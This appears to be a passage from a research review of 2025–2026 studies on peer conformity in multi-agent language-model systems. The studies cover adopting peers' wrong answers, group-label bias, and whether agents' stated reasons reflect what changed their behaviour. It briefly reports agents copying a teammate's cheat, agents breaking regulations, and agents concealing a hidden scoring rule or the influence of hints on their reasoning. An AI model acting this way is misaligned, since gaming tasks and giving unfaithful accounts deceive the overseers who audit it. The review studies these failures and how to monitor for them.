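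In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same medical questions with and without peers. When two peers gave the same wrong answer, the model adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, and in none of those 15 had it given that answer alone. With a single peer, it adopted the wrong answer in none of 20 cases. On chest X-rays, the model gave the peers' wrong reading at least 97% of the time with the peers in view, compared with 40% to 46% of the time alone. The X-ray experiment used only 35 images from ten patients, but a larger set from another hospital also showed a big difference.

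Some studies of peer pressure observe how much agents agree with each other but don't assign it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents in debates most often abandoned a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. Question difficulty could help explain this result, because an agent is more likely to be alone with the right answer on a hard question and may be less sure of that answer whatever its peers say.

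### Whether agents favour their own kind

If agents yielded more to copies of themselves than to other models, tests with identical teammates would overstate how much they conform in mixed teams. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open-weight models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers and varied only how they described the group.

| Description of the peers | Wrong answer adopted |
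|---|---|
| no group | 13.3% |
| same model family | 16.4% |
| different model family | 6.9% |
| same arbitrary colour group | 16.4% |
| other arbitrary colour group | 4.2% |

The increase in conformity to peers of the same family was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but the decrease for peers of a different family was (p = 0.007). So models yielded more to their own family than to another mainly because they discounted the other. The different family was always GPT, so the models may have been responding to that particular name. Arbitrary colour groups had an equally large or larger effect, which suggests that the models respond to being told they share a group rather than to anything specific about their own family. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to peers without a group fell to 6.7%, and the differences between families were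 no longer significant.

Other labels for the peers can have a larger effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) randomly made the peers' answers correct half the time, so the answers carried no information. On one reading test, models followed nine wrong peers 36.5% of the time when the peers were labelled in the prompt as human experts, and 16.0% of the time when they were labelled as other language models.

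*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether an agent favours its own earlier answer. It compared how often an agent switched to its peer's answer with how often it kept its own, in cases where two copies of a model disagreed. Without labels showing whose answer was whose, the two rates should be equal on average, because both answers came from the same model. For Qwen2.5-32B on a general-knowledge test, the switching rate exceeded the keeping rate by 0.608 with labels and by only 0.024 without them, so nearly all of the model's apparent deference depended on the labels.

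Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found the opposite preference. They swapped the labels on an agent's answer and a peer's answer without changing the text, and all three models they tested moved towards whichever text carried the "own" label. The odds of choosing that answer over the other rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, agents copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The direction of the preference seems to depend on the model and the task.

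In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public, and five did when the vote would also affect their evaluation. Neither change gave the models any information about the fruit. Bito and colleagues call this normative conformity, by analogy with people who seek approval, but the experiment shows only that models respond to these descriptions of the vote, not that they want approval.

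### The reasons agents give

The reason an agent gives for its behaviour may not have changed what it did. Vaid's agents often cited the acceptance of a teammate's cheat, and the label experiments confirm that acceptance mattered. But 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no labels and no sentence about acceptance, so many of the agents that cited acceptance would probably have cheated anyway.

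Agents may also decide before they write their reasons. Batra and colleagues took agents that were about to change their answer and made them choose before they had written any reasoning. In debates, Qwen3.5-9B already chose its eventual new answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% in a control condition where agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52% and 35%).

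Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer, even if it doesn't reliably report what caused that answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), hints inserted into models' reasoning led them to omit something they almost always included in their answers, reducing its frequency by 73 to 92 percentage points. As the title indicates, the models did not acknowledge the influence.

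Agents may mention a relevant fact without mentioning the one that changed their behaviour. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the agent referred to the regulation it was breaking. These references help an auditor find violations, but they don't show whether news about a peer changed the agent's decision. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues gave agents a hidden scoring rule that rewarded a wrong answer. One of the 10 agents that moved to that answer in the text tasks mentioned the rule, as did one of the 134 that did so in the imaging tasks.

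Models' general statements about their peers can be just as misleading. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but chose the algorithm more often when they had to bet on one or the other.

Asking the agent again without its peers is a more direct check. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues compared this private repeat with a language model that read only the transcript and judged whether peers had changed the agent's answer. The transcript reader did well on text questions, but on chest X-rays it wrongly reported peer influence in 94% of the cases where peers had not changed the answer, compared with 13% for the private repeat. The comparison favours the repeat because the researchers defined peer influence by a similar test of the agent alone. But a transcript in which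 everyone agrees looks much the same whether the agent copied its peers or reached the answer independently.
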